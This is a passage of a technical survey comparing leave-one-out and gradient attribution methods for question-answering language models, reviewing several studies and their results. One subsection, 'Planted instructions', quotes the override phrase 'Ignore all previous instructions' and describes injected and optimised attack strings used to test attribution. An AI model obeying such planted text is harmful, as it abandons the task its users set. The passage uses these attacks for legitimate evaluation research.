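A good reply to the charge of circularity is that leave-one-out measures exactly what some people want to know. An engineer deciding whether to drop a passage from a model's context needs to know what will happen without it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) similarly object that gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people usually care about removing or substantially changing part of the input.

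Deleting a word and substantially changing it are different interventions. Someone who wants to know whether the model compared two dates would learn more by changing one from 2003 to 1925 than by deleting it. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deletion, so it won't necessarily predict the effect of that change better than a gradient explanation does.

### Faithful to which interventions?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* offers a definition that makes this dispute more precise. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a model, a stated set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions:

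- Agreement: for every intervention in the set, the change predicted from the scores differs from the observed change by no more than ξ.
- Validity: the model's training covered the kinds of input that the interventions produce.

In the example with three sentences, which method passes depends on the set of removals and the tolerance, even though the methods and the model stay the same. If the set contains only single-sentence removals and the tolerance is zero, leave-one-out passes because its scores are the measured effects of those removals. The rival fails because its prediction for A is wrong by 1.1. If the set is the four removals in the table and the tolerance is 1.2, the rival passes because its largest error is 1.1, while leave-one-out fails because it underestimates the effect of removing A and B together by 2.1.

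If the intervention is a small enough change to an embedding, the gradient predicts its effect as accurately as we like, while leave-one-out doesn't predict it. But most people want a gradient score to estimate a larger effect, and the score then has to meet the agreement condition for that effect.

The validity condition builds the out-of-distribution objection into the definition. It is demanding, and most language models would fail it for masked tokens. It also suits the researchers who proposed it, who work at Guide Labs and built Steerling-8B, a model that learned from masked text throughout its training. That doesn't make the condition wrong, but a score can still be ambiguous when the condition is met. A model that has learned to work with masked text may infer a missing "1932" from "pre-Code", in which case masking the date is valid but still gives the date a low score.

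In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported results that depended on the intervention. In their main experiments, which used swapping, some gradient methods did very well. On an addition task with Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients and the learned ranking both scored 0.52 on a measure that rewards finding a small set of components that preserves the answer. AttnLRP scored 0.43, and gradient times input scored 0.02, the same as a random order.

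They then repeated the experiments, replacing values with zeros instead of swapping them. The gradient methods that had done well with swapping lost most of their advantage. AttnLRP did much better than expected gradients, a method related to integrated gradients that takes less compute, although expected gradients had done better on addition with swapping. The learned ranking, which they retrained with zeros, did well with both kinds of replacement.

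Swapping is probably the better guide in this case. It gives each component a value that it takes on a real input, whereas zero may be a value it never takes, so zeroing may partly measure how the model reacts to an unfamiliar value. These are internal components, so we can't assume that gradient scores for input words would suffer in the same way. But replacing a word with a zero vector, a mask token or a different word involves the same kind of choice. If an explanation method leads under one replacement, we need to check that it also leads under another before we credit the method.

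## Which is more faithful for extractive and yes/no question answering?

In direct comparisons on extractive and yes/no question answering, leave-one-out is more faithful than gradient methods for some models and less faithful for others. It does best on models that learned to handle mask tokens during training. The experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used BERT and RoBERTa models with at most about 355 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models in use today.

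### A word that decides the answer

Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared occlusion with integrated gradients on the five models they had tested by swapping the comparison words in questions. If a model answers The Mask of Fu Manchu when the question contains "earlier" and Blind Shaft when it contains "later", the comparison word determines which film the model names, because nothing else has changed. We therefore expect a faithful explanation to give that word a high score.

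Their alignment score measures how often this happens. A question counts as aligned if it meets two conditions:

- The model gives exactly the right answer to both the original question and the edited one.
- The comparison word scores significantly higher than a group of other question words, according to a one-sided t-test at the 5% level.

The group of other words leaves out the two titles and the verbs, so in our example it contains words such as "which", "film" and "or". Suppose five such words score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Their average is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so "earlier" would have to score more than about 0.43 to pass.

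If the scores had nothing to do with a word's role, about 5% of questions would pass by chance. Ray Choudhury and colleagues checked this by splitting the tokens into random groups. Occlusion then passed for 5.6% to 8.2% of questions. Integrated gradients passed for 5.2% to 7.3% when they reduced each token's vector to its L2 norm, but for 11.3% to 28.9% with two other ways of reducing it. They therefore used the L2 norm, which is why their integrated-gradients scores have no sign.

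The table shows the results for comparison questions. The second column is the score for overlap with the right answer after the swap.

| Model | Overlap after the swap | Alignment, occlusion (%) | Alignment, integrated gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 45.3 | 16.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT-medium | 96.5 | 42.0 | 82.2 |
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| BERT-large | 93.1 | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.9 | 67.0 | 33.8 |

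Occlusion's alignment rises with model size up to BERT-base and then levels off. The alignment of integrated gradients stays above 80% up to BERT-base and then falls to about 34%.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that integrated gradients doesn't reliably capture how the models work and occlusion does so better, because larger models cope better with swapped words and only occlusion's alignment rises with model size. The other is that integrated gradients is faithful, and the models' heavy reliance on the comparison word is a weakness. BERT-small did well on questions with the most common comparison words and badly on the rest, so the high scores integrated gradients gives those words may accurately reflect a crude strategy. The researchers leave the choice between the two explanations to future work.

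The first explanation has a problem because of how the percentages were calculated. The paper defines the alignment score as a share of all the questions in a dataset, but the reported figures can't have been calculated that way. BERT-small's overlap score of 45.3 means that it gave exactly right answers to at most 45.3% of the edited questions, so its alignment of 86.3% must be a share of the questions it answered correctly both times.

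In that smaller set, the comparison word decided every model's answer to every question. So we have no reason to expect alignment to rise with model size, and higher alignment is better for small models too. By this standard, integrated gradients did better on the three smaller models and occlusion on the two larger ones. For BERT-small, occlusion gave the comparison word a clearly higher score in only about one question in six.

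Occlusion may give "earlier" a low score because the model can guess the masked word. "Earlier", "first" and "older" were about twice as frequent in the training data as all the other comparison words together. A model that reads "Which film came out [mask]" may therefore treat it as a question about the earlier film and return the same answer as it did without the mask. This would not explain why the problem is so much worse in the smaller models.

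The second explanation doesn't fit the larger models well. RoBERTa-large almost always changed its answer correctly when the comparison word changed, so it clearly uses the word. Both RoBERTa-large and BERT-large also still seem to rely on the specific comparison words they saw in training. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues used opposites that were missing from the training data, such as "less recently", RoBERTa-large's overlap score fell from 98.9 to 77.2, and BERT-large's fell from 93.1 to 68.7.

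A third possible cause is the choice of target score. Both methods explained the start logit of the answer, not the difference between the logits of the two titles. "Earlier" helps the model choose between the titles, but "film" may raise the logits of both by showing what kind of answer to return. An explanation that scores "film" above "earlier" could then be accurate about the start logit, even though "earlier" decided the answer. This would explain some low alignment scores, but it applies to both methods, so it can't easily explain why they move in opposite directions.

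The comparison between BERT-base and BERT-large is the best evidence against integrated gradients. The two models handled swapped words almost equally well, and occlusion gave them similar alignment scores, but the integrated gradients score fell by 50 points from BERT-base to BERT-large. That score therefore probably depends on something other than how the model uses comparison words. Depth is one possible cause, since BERT-large and RoBERTa-large both have 24 layers and the other models have at most 12, but the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of other differences between the models.

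The results for coreference questions, which require working out who a word such as "he" refers to, follow the same pattern. Occlusion's alignment rises from 33.3% for BERT-small to 69.7% for RoBERTa-large, while integrated gradients' alignment falls from 83.3% to 33.3%. But this evidence is much weaker because Ray Choudhury and colleagues edited only 100 of these questions. BERT-small had an overlap score of 29.4 on the edited versions, so its percentages come from at most 29 questions.

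The edits also don't show that the words in the chain of references decided the answer, whereas we know that a comparison word did. In one example, the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt at Auschwitz, and the answer is Górecki. The edit adds a nephew called Mike Wazowski and the statement that "he" had an aunt there. A model can find the new answer by picking a name close to the matching words, without connecting "he" to Wazowski.

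### Training a model to expect masks

Occlusion is also at a disadvantage in these experiments because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prepare a model for masked input. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues removed this disadvantage with masked fine-tuning. They leave half of the examples in each training batch unchanged and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each of the other examples. The model learns to give the correct answer in both cases.

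Masked fine-tuning didn't reduce performance on ordinary text in any of the 16 datasets. When everything was masked, a model with masked fine-tuning did about as well as always choosing the most common answer, while a model with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

Coping with random masks doesn't guarantee that a model can cope with masks placed by an attribution method, so they added a statistical check. They ran the model on validation examples with random masks and recorded the numbers in its internal vectors, keeping the highest value of each number across the tokens. For a new masked input, let q be the share of recorded values that are lower than the new one. Then

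p = min(q, 1 − q)

is small if the new value is unusually low or unusually high. Standard formulas combine these p-values within each layer and then across layers, so that thousands of separate checks don't produce a false alarm.

With masked fine-tuning, the masked inputs passed this check almost everywhere. Madsen and colleagues note that a pass doesn't prove an input is in-distribution, because the check may have missed something. They attribute one of the failures, on fully masked bAbI-2 stories, to a fault in the check.

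They then tested the explanations as in Recursive ROAR, recalculating the scores after each round of masking, but did not retrain the model. They report the area between the curves for masking by score and masking at random, both as a raw value and relative to an ideal method with unsigned scores.

The table gives the relative scores for RoBERTa-base. The bAbI questions need one, two or three facts from an artificial story, and the model picks the answer from a fixed list. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about passages of real text. The table also includes SST, the film review extracts, for comparison.

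| Dataset | Leave-one-out, signed | Integrated gradients, signed | Leave-one-out, unsigned | Integrated gradients, unsigned | Gradient norm (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI-1 | 129.9 | 124.2 | 91.2 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| bAbI-2 | 136.0 | 136.3 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| bAbI-3 | 160.5 | 152.5 | 97.0 | 100.9 | 97.3 |
| BoolQ | 323.1 | 118.3 | 65.2 | about 37 | 50.1 |
| SST | 171.3 | 105.6 | 54.9 | 45.3 | 40.4 |

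On the three bAbI datasets, the confidence intervals for signed leave-one-out and signed integrated gradients overlap, so neither is clearly more faithful. On BoolQ and the film reviews, leave-one-out is much more faithful.

A score above 100 means that masking words by their importance scores lowered performance more than masking everything. This is possible because a signed method can mask the words that support the right answer and leave the words that oppose it, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The BoolQ score is so large partly because even the ideal method has little room to lower performance, which inflates the score. RoBERTa-base answers 80% of the questions correctly, and always giving the more common answer would get 62%.

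The plain area is easier to interpret. Accuracy on BoolQ, averaged over all masking levels, was 26.3 points lower with leave-one-out than with random masking, and 9.6 points lower with integrated gradients. On bAbI-2, it was 40.2 points lower with leave-one-out and 40.3 points lower with integrated gradients.

Leave-one-out also leads on BoolQ with RoBERTa-large, where the relative scores are 242.9 for signed leave-one-out and 65.6 for signed integrated gradients. With this model, leave-one-out is clearly ahead on bAbI-1 as well, by 125.2 to 102.4.

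The methods probably nearly tie on bAbI because the stories are simple. Madsen and colleagues point out that a score above 90 without signs suggests that only a few words matter for the answer. If so, any reasonable method will find them, and we can't use the dataset to tell which method would do better on a passage where the relevant information is harder to find.

It isn't entirely clear whether the BoolQ result comes from masking passages or questions. Madsen and colleagues report masking the passage and keeping the question. They also tested beam search, which looks for the most damaging order in which to mask the tokens. Its running time grows with the square of the number of tokens, yet it took 33 minutes on BoolQ's 3,270 test examples and almost 21 hours on the 1,000 examples in bAbI-2. Those times would make more sense if they had masked BoolQ's short questions instead of its passages.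 In that case, the result is about question words, and masking those can leave a question with no right answer.

### How much the training favours masking

Masked fine-tuning makes the test more valid, but it also helps leave-one-out more than integrated gradients. Leave-one-out replaces a token with the mask token, which appeared constantly in these models' training. Madsen and colleagues started integrated gradients from a zero vector, which never appeared in training, and used 20 steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found to be usually enough. Starting from mask tokens would have made the comparison fairer. In the planted-token experiments of Bastings and colleagues, integrated gradients found far more of the planted tokens when it started from mask tokens than when it started from a zero vector.

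The test is also circular, as removal tests generally are, and recalculating the scores makes this worse. After each round of masking, signed leave-one-out finds the tokens whose masking would now do the most damage, and the test then masks them. This comes close to searching for the best possible result on the test. On BoolQ, signed leave-one-out scored higher than beam search (323.1 to 261.4), which is designed to do that search but is only approximate.

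Madsen and colleagues expected removal-based methods to do well because these methods can use the model's new ability to handle masks. They argue that this is a benefit, because the model's explanations become more faithful. I think this is right for someone who can choose how to train a model and wants to know what masking would do, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model trained in the ordinary way. Madsen and colleagues did not run the same test on such models, because masked inputs would be out-of-distribution and the results would be hard to interpret.

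### Which way a word pushes

Much of leave-one-out's advantage in these experiments comes from its sign. On BoolQ, dropping the sign lowers its score from 323.1 to 65.2 and shrinks its lead over integrated gradients from about 205 points to about 28. On the bAbI datasets, all three unsigned scores are within four points of each other.

The sign matters because a passage usually contains evidence both for and against an answer. Suppose three words support "yes" and two support "no". An unsigned method may rank all five highly, and masking them all leaves neither answer favored. A signed method picks out the three that support "yes", and masking only those changes the model's answer to "no".

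Madsen and colleagues note that it may be unfair to compare signed and unsigned scores, because only signed scores can distinguish words that support an answer from words that oppose it. That is a reasonable concern for their test. But someone who asks why a model answered "yes" normally wants to know which words supported that answer, so unsigned scores leave out useful information.

The sign of gradient times input is often wrong, so including it can lower the method's score. On BoolQ with RoBERTa-base, the method scored 21.3 without the sign and −16.0 with it. The negative score means that masking the words it ranked as most supportive did less damage than masking words at random. With the sign, it scored below zero on 8 of the 16 datasets. Its three results on the bAbI stories were better, between 60.5 and 96.7, but each was still lower than without the sign.

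Integrated gradients also multiplies a gradient by the input, yet keeping the sign of its scores improved its results on all four question answering datasets. This may be because it averages the gradient along a path to the real input. The slope at the real input can have the opposite sign to the total change when a word is removed, and averaging should make this less likely. But in 2025, You and colleagues found almost no correlation between integrated gradients and leave-one-out in BERT review classifiers. The question answering models had masked fine-tuning, and the signs may be less reliable in models without it.

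Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, proposed a direct test for wrong signs. It takes the token with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and removes it. If e is that token's score, the explanation fails when

e × (f(x) − f(x without the token)) < 0

where f is the model's confidence in its original answer. An explanation fails, for example, if it gives its largest score to a word that supposedly supports the answer, but removing the word makes the model more confident.

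They applied the test to nine methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, and concluded that almost all gave scores with the wrong sign. Methods that can only give positive scores, such as raw attention weights, did worst. Methods that multiply attention weights by their gradients did much better. They also found that standard removal tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect the problem.

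The test can't show whether gradient signs are worse than leave-one-out signs. The expression in brackets is the token's leave-one-out score, so leave-one-out can't fail if it uses the same target and the same kind of removal. For any other method, the test measures how often the method's top token has the same sign as that token's leave-one-out score. Liu, Li and colleagues reduced the dependence on one kind of removal by averaging over three: deleting the token, hiding it from attention and masking it.

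Another limitation is that the experiments tested transformers only on questions about images. For text, including the bAbI-1 questions, they used LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer. The results therefore show that wrong signs are a common problem, but not how common they are in a transformer that answers questions about text.

### Predicting the answer to an edited question

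In 2021, Ye and colleagues tested how well the scores from attribution methods predict whether a RoBERTa model will change its answer when they edit an example. They computed the scores from the original example alone and made realistic edits, so the test avoids both masked inputs and circularity.

They tested three kinds of question:

- For yes/no questions from HotpotQA, they changed the properties that the model should compare. One question asks whether two astronauts are both from Germany, and the edits swap "French" and "German" in the text. If the words for those properties had a high total score, they predicted that the answer would change.
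- For HotpotQA questions that require two steps, they added a sentence that fits only the main part of the question. If the main part received a large share of the question's total score, they predicted that the new sentence would mislead the model.
- For SQuAD, they used an existing set of misleading sentences. If the names and numbers in the question had a high total score, they predicted that the model would resist.

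One of the two-step questions describes a woman and asks what government position she held. The scores linked the answer mostly to the words "what government position". When Ye and colleagues added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model answered with Clinton's position, apparently ignoring the question's description of the woman.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the number of original examples in brackets. LIME and SHAP both fit a linear model to the effects of random removals, but they weight the removals differently.

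| Basis of the prediction | Yes/no (50) | Two-step (50) | Misleading SQuAD sentences (276) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| The model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| Attention pairs, all layers together | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Attention pairs, one layer at a time | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

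On HotpotQA, the two removal-based methods and integrated gradients performed about equally well. All three made 36 correct predictions out of 50 on the yes/no questions, and they were at most two predictions apart on the two-step questions. On SQuAD, LIME made about 17 more correct predictions than integrated gradients, out of 276. This is some evidence for removal, but Ye and colleagues report significance tests only for their own method against the others, not for LIME against integrated gradients.

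The accuracies are also somewhat too high, because each prediction depends on a threshold for what counts as a high score, and Ye and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the same examples they used to measure accuracy. They therefore also report a measure that needs no threshold, the chance that a random example where the prediction should be positive has a higher score than one where it should be negative. By this measure, integrated gradients did better than LIME on both kinds of HotpotQA question (75.2 to 73.6 and 77.9 to 71.4) but worse on SQuAD (61.1 to 68.3).

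The methods did not include plain leave-one-out, and we can't assume it would do as well as LIME or SHAP. Those two remove many tokens at once, so they can detect a word that matters only when another word is missing. If a text mentions a property more than once, leave-one-out may give each mention a score near zero. But leave-one-out keeps almost all of the text, so its inputs are closer to ordinary text than those of LIME and SHAP.

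### Scores for pairs of words

The best predictions came from a method that scores pairs of tokens. It starts from the model's attention weights. If A is the weight with which one token draws on another in a given layer and head, the score for that link is

A × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂A) dα

where the slope is taken after multiplying the attention weights by α. This is integrated gradients applied to attention weights instead of embeddings. Adding up the scores for all layers and heads gives a single score for each pair of tokens.

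An earlier version scaled the weights in every layer at once. Ye and colleagues object that the attention in higher layers depends on the attention in lower layers, so forcing them all to change together distorts the slopes. Their version scales the weights in one layer and lets the model compute the others as usual. On the yes/no questions, this change raised accuracy from 66% to 84%.

That improvement is as important as the use of pairs. Before the change, the attention method did worse on the yes/no questions than the single-token methods. Archipelago, a removal-based method that also scores pairs, did worse still, with accuracies of 56.0% and 62.0% on the HotpotQA questions and 58.6% on SQuAD. It keeps only a few tokens and masks the rest, which Ye and colleagues say can give a question answering model nonsensical input.

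Pairs therefore seem to help only when the method that scores them is good. With 50 examples, even the lead of 84% over 72% comes from only six predictions. The significance tests favour the new method over integrated gradients on the yes/no questions and on SQuAD, but not on the two-step questions. The new method is also based on gradients, so gradients alone can't explain the poor results of integrated gradients on single tokens.

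Ye and colleagues found that reordering a text's paragraphs often changed the model's answer, and that none of these methods could predict this. They suspect the model had learned to expect the answer near the beginning, for example in the first paragraph. A score for each word or pair of words can't show that the model relied on where the words were.

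## Which is more faithful for generative question answering?

With generative models, the best removal-based methods beat gradients when the sources are sentences, but gradients sometimes win when the sources are tokens. The best sentence-level methods remove many sentences at once, and they also beat leave-one-out. The experiments date from 2024 to 2026 and used models with about 4 to 72 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024.

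### Longer texts and longer answers

A generative model can read a whole article before it answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used texts from TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. These texts averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. Their HotpotQA texts averaged 42. Scoring every token in such texts by removing it would take thousands of forward passes, so most researchers score sentences instead.

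This creates a problem for gradients, which come as one vector per token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the L1 norms of a sentence's tokens, which favours long sentences. Suppose one sentence has thirty unimportant tokens, each with a norm of 0.1, and another has one decisive token with a norm of 1.0 and nine tokens with norms of 0.1. The first scores 3.0 and the second 1.9, so the unimportant sentence ranks higher. Liu and colleagues instead take the square root of the sum of squares, which gives 0.55 and 1.04 and ranks the decisive sentence higher. Leave-one-out doesn't need to combine token scores, because it removes the whole sentence at once.

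Longer answers also have more in them to explain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each response into sentences and explain one at a time, using the probability

p(statement | C, Q, response so far)

where C is the text and Q the question. Suppose a model writes "The Mask of Fu Manchu came out in 1932. It is therefore the earlier film." To explain the second sentence, we keep the first one in place, and it already contains the date. Removing the date from the text may then change little, and the gradient for the date may be small for the same reason. Both methods would be right about the second sentence taken alone, and both could mislead someone who wanted to know where the conclusion came from.

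In a left-to-right model, a sentence can influence the answer directly, when the answer's tokens attend to it, or indirectly, when tokens in between pick up its information and pass it on. The question's tokens can do this because the question usually comes after the text. Leave-one-out and the gradient both account for direct and indirect influence, while the attention weights between the answer and a sentence account only for direct influence.

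### How ContextCite works

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a simple formula for what happens when sentences go missing. It has five steps:

1. Choose a random half of the sentences, on average, by giving each one an even chance of staying.
2. Give the model only those sentences and record the probability of its original response.
3. Convert that probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
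4. Repeat this between 32 and 256 times.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fit minimises

(1/2n) Σ_i (g_i − b − w · v_i)² + λ Σ_j |w_j|

where n is the number of removals, g_i the log-odds after removal i, v_i a list with 1 for each sentence present and 0 for each one absent, w the weights and b a constant. The second term, known as the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Without it, 32 removals could not settle the scores of 98 sentences, the number in one of their examples, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. The penalty makes sense if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this with Llama-3-8B by counting the sentences whose removal at least halved or doubled a statement's probability, and the count was usually small even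 in long texts.

ContextCite treats duplicates differently from leave-one-out. In the earlier example, either of two sentences is enough for the answer, so the target score is 1 if at least one is present. When the first sentence is present, the score is always 1. When it is absent, the score is 1 half of the time, because the second sentence is present half of the time. The difference of 0.5 is the first sentence's weight if we ignore the penalty, whereas leave-one-out gives it a weight of 0.

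If the model needs both sentences, the same calculation also gives 0.5 to each. So ContextCite gives the same scores as integrated gradients in these examples, and it also cannot distinguish a model that needs both sentences from a model that needs only one.

ContextCite can also take less computation than leave-one-out. With 32 removals that each keep about half of the text, it processes roughly as much text as 16 full passes, while leave-one-out needs about 166 passes on TyDi QA and 42 on HotpotQA. With 256 removals, however, ContextCite would take about three times as much computation as leave-one-out on HotpotQA.

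### ContextCite against its rivals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, gradient norm, average attention weights and semantic similarity. Semantic similarity scores a sentence by how close its meaning is to that of the response, without using the model being explained. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and a set of news articles to summarise. They measured the top-k log-probability drop for one, three and five sentences, and the LDS.

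They report that ContextCite, with only 32 removals, matched or beat every other method they tested on all three datasets with both models. The result held when they added Mistral-7B and another set of questions, and in a smaller test of Llama-3-70B that included HotpotQA. On the top-1 drop, ContextCite can at best have matched leave-one-out, which always picks the sentence whose removal causes the largest drop.

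ContextCite, a removal-based method, can therefore beat the gradient norm on long texts. But it also beat leave-one-out, so this doesn't establish that leave-one-out beats the gradient norm on larger groups or the LDS.

ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS because it fits its weights to the effects of random removals, and the LDS tests how well scores predict the effects of other random removals. Gradient norms are not fitted to removal effects. They also have no sign, so a sentence that strongly opposes the answer gets a high score. The LDS treats that score as a prediction that removing the sentence will make the answer much less likely, when removing it actually makes the answer more likely.

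Among the gradient methods, the L1 norm did slightly better than the L2 norm, and gradient times input did worse than the L1 norm. Bastings and colleagues found the same gap between norms and gradient times input in BERT classifiers, so it is less likely to be specific to one kind of model. The comparison did not include integrated gradients. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also used the L1 norm to represent gradients, so this line of research has mostly compared removal with the simplest gradient method.

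The results for attention were less consistent across models. Average attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did quite badly with Phi-3-mini, so testing it only on Llama would not have revealed this weakness.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on the DROP questions using single words as sources. ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than when the sources were sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, or that words may depend on each other too strongly for a linear formula to capture.

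### Planted instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in texts, much as Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in training data. An attacker can hide a sentence such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in a web page that a model will read. If the model follows the instruction, we know which sentence caused its response, and a faithful method should rank that sentence first.

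With Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of the 91 cases where the attack worked. With Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten instructions and 85% of 22 character strings that an algorithm had optimised to make the model refuse a request. Both Phi-3-mini figures are below the 95% minimum given in the paper's main text.

One of ContextCite's apparent failures may have been a correct attribution. The planted string was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake in New York. ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire outside the United Nations. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the planted string, the model still refused. The assumption that the string caused the refusal was therefore wrong, and ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

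These results cover only ContextCite, so they don't help us choose between leave-one-out and gradients. A planted instruction is also unusually easy to identify, because a single sentence changes the entire response.

### Choosing which sentences to remove

Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, showed that removal-based methods can differ considerably from one another. Their method, CAMAB, also fits a linear formula, but it uses earlier results to choose the next removal. It keeps a range of plausible scores for each sentence, draws one score at random from each range, and gives the model only the sentences whose drawn scores are positive. The result narrows the ranges, so the next draw concentrates on sentences that look important or remain uncertain.

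They tested it on 10,000 examples from each dataset with Llama-3.1-8B and allowed each method 40 calls to the model. The table shows how much the answer's log-probability, averaged over its tokens, dropped when they removed the one or five highest-scored sentences.

| Method | HotpotQA, top 1 | HotpotQA, top 5 | TyDi QA, top 1 | TyDi QA, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 0.521 | 0.717 | 0.596 | 0.893 |
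| SHAP | 0.475 | 0.648 | 0.596 | 0.872 |
| ContextCite | 0.429 | 0.632 | 0.429 | 0.631 |
| Random order | 0.024 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.373 |

ContextCite came last of the three on both sets of questions. With so few calls, its penalty may set the weights of some important sentences to zero. Pan and colleagues concede that SHAP and ContextCite may catch up when the number of calls doesn't matter.

The comparison did not include leave-one-out, which would have been a strong rival on HotpotQA. No method can beat it on the top-1 drop, and it needs about 43 model calls for a text of 42 sentences, only slightly more than the 40 allowed. On TyDi QA, it would need about four times as many calls as the other methods.

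### Approximating leave-one-out

Liu and colleagues developed AttriBoT, a set of shortcuts for computing leave-one-out scores, to reduce the time spent on repeated passes through large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Besides the caching described earlier, they use hierarchical removal and proxy models.

Hierarchical removal starts with paragraphs. Suppose a text has ten paragraphs of four sentences each. We remove each paragraph in turn, keep only the two whose removal does the most damage, and then remove their eight sentences one at a time. With ordinary leave-one-out, the model has to read 40 × 39 = 1,560 sentences. With the hierarchical version, it reads 10 × 36 = 360 for the paragraphs and 8 × 7 = 56 for the sentences, or 416 in all, so the hierarchical version is 3.75 times as fast by this measure.

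A proxy is a smaller model from the same family. We give it the large model's answer, rather than having it write its own, and measure how its probability for that answer changes when we remove a sentence. A one-billion-parameter model takes about a seventieth of the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model, so in theory the proxy and the hierarchy together make the example about 260 times as fast, even without caching.

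On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.88. A more careful version uses the smaller model only to discard unpromising sentences and scores the rest with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-ranked sentences included 85% of those that mattered most to the large model's output.

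To compare methods, Liu and colleagues compute the true leave-one-out scores and use a statistical test to find the sentences whose scores are unusually high. They then use average precision to measure how near the top each method ranks these sentences. A method scores 1 if it ranks them above all the others. If there are two such sentences and a method ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

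AttriBoT can reportedly be more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out while approximating it more closely than earlier methods, including gradient norm. At that speed, computing the scores takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. The main exception was attention with Qwen 72B, which did about 10 points better than attention with Llama 70B and matched the true leave-one-out ranking better than AttriBoT did with the same amount of computation.

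This comparison measures closeness to leave-one-out, not faithfulness in general. Exact leave-one-out would score 1 even on texts with duplicate facts, and a gradient method would score lower for highlighting the duplicates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and strongly recommend deleting duplicate passages first. A gradient norm also scores lower when it ranks a distracting sentence highly, because the statistical test checks only for sentences that support the answer.

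A proxy with one billion parameters doesn't work in the same way as a model with 70 billion, yet their scores nearly agree on HotpotQA. Leave-one-out may therefore largely measure where the text states the answer, which would be much the same for any competent model or person. The scores also agreed well with the sentences that people had marked as important, and a version of AttriBoT that was 300 times as fast lost only 10% of that agreement. This makes HotpotQA a poor test of whether a method can detect that a particular model is using the text badly. The scores aren't necessarily wrong, since two models that use the text sensibly should have similar explanations.

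### Combining gradients with attention

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares gradient and removal-based methods with tokens as sources. It also proposes Grad-ELLM, a gradient method for models that generate one token at a time.

In each attention layer, the position that is about to produce the next token collects a weighted sum of vectors from all the earlier positions. Write λ_i for the attention weight on position i, v_i for the vector it supplies, and w for the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the sum. The score of token i in that layer is

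H_i = max(0, λ_i (w · v_i))

which estimates how much that token's contribution raises the logit. Grad-ELLM adds up these scores over several layers. Like CP-LRP, it treats the attention weights as constants, so it avoids the slope of the softmax. It also replaces the usual weights with flatter ones, because softmax tends to give nearly all the weight to a few tokens.

H_i may not accurately measure what token i contributed, for two reasons. By the later layers, the vector at position i contains information from earlier tokens, so a high score for a word in the question may be due to a word in the text. The flatter weights also differ from the ones the model used, so λ_i v_i is no longer the token's contribution.

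### Counting what remains

Huang and Chan had to fix the test before comparing methods. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which other researchers introduced in 2024, are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that avoid a sharp cut-off between important and unimportant tokens. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding, which is otherwise replaced with a vector of zeros. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so tokens with high scores are the most likely to be zeroed out.

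Both measures use the Hellinger distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the change, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If D is that distance and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D / D₀

where D comes from keeping the high-scored tokens in the first formula and from removing them in the second.

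Soft-NS is flawed because a method can do well on it by giving every token a high score, which lets the model keep more of its input. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132. The plain gradient kept 21 and got 0.087, and Value Zeroing, a removal-based method, kept 8 and got 0.032. Only Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 tokens, did better than random scores.

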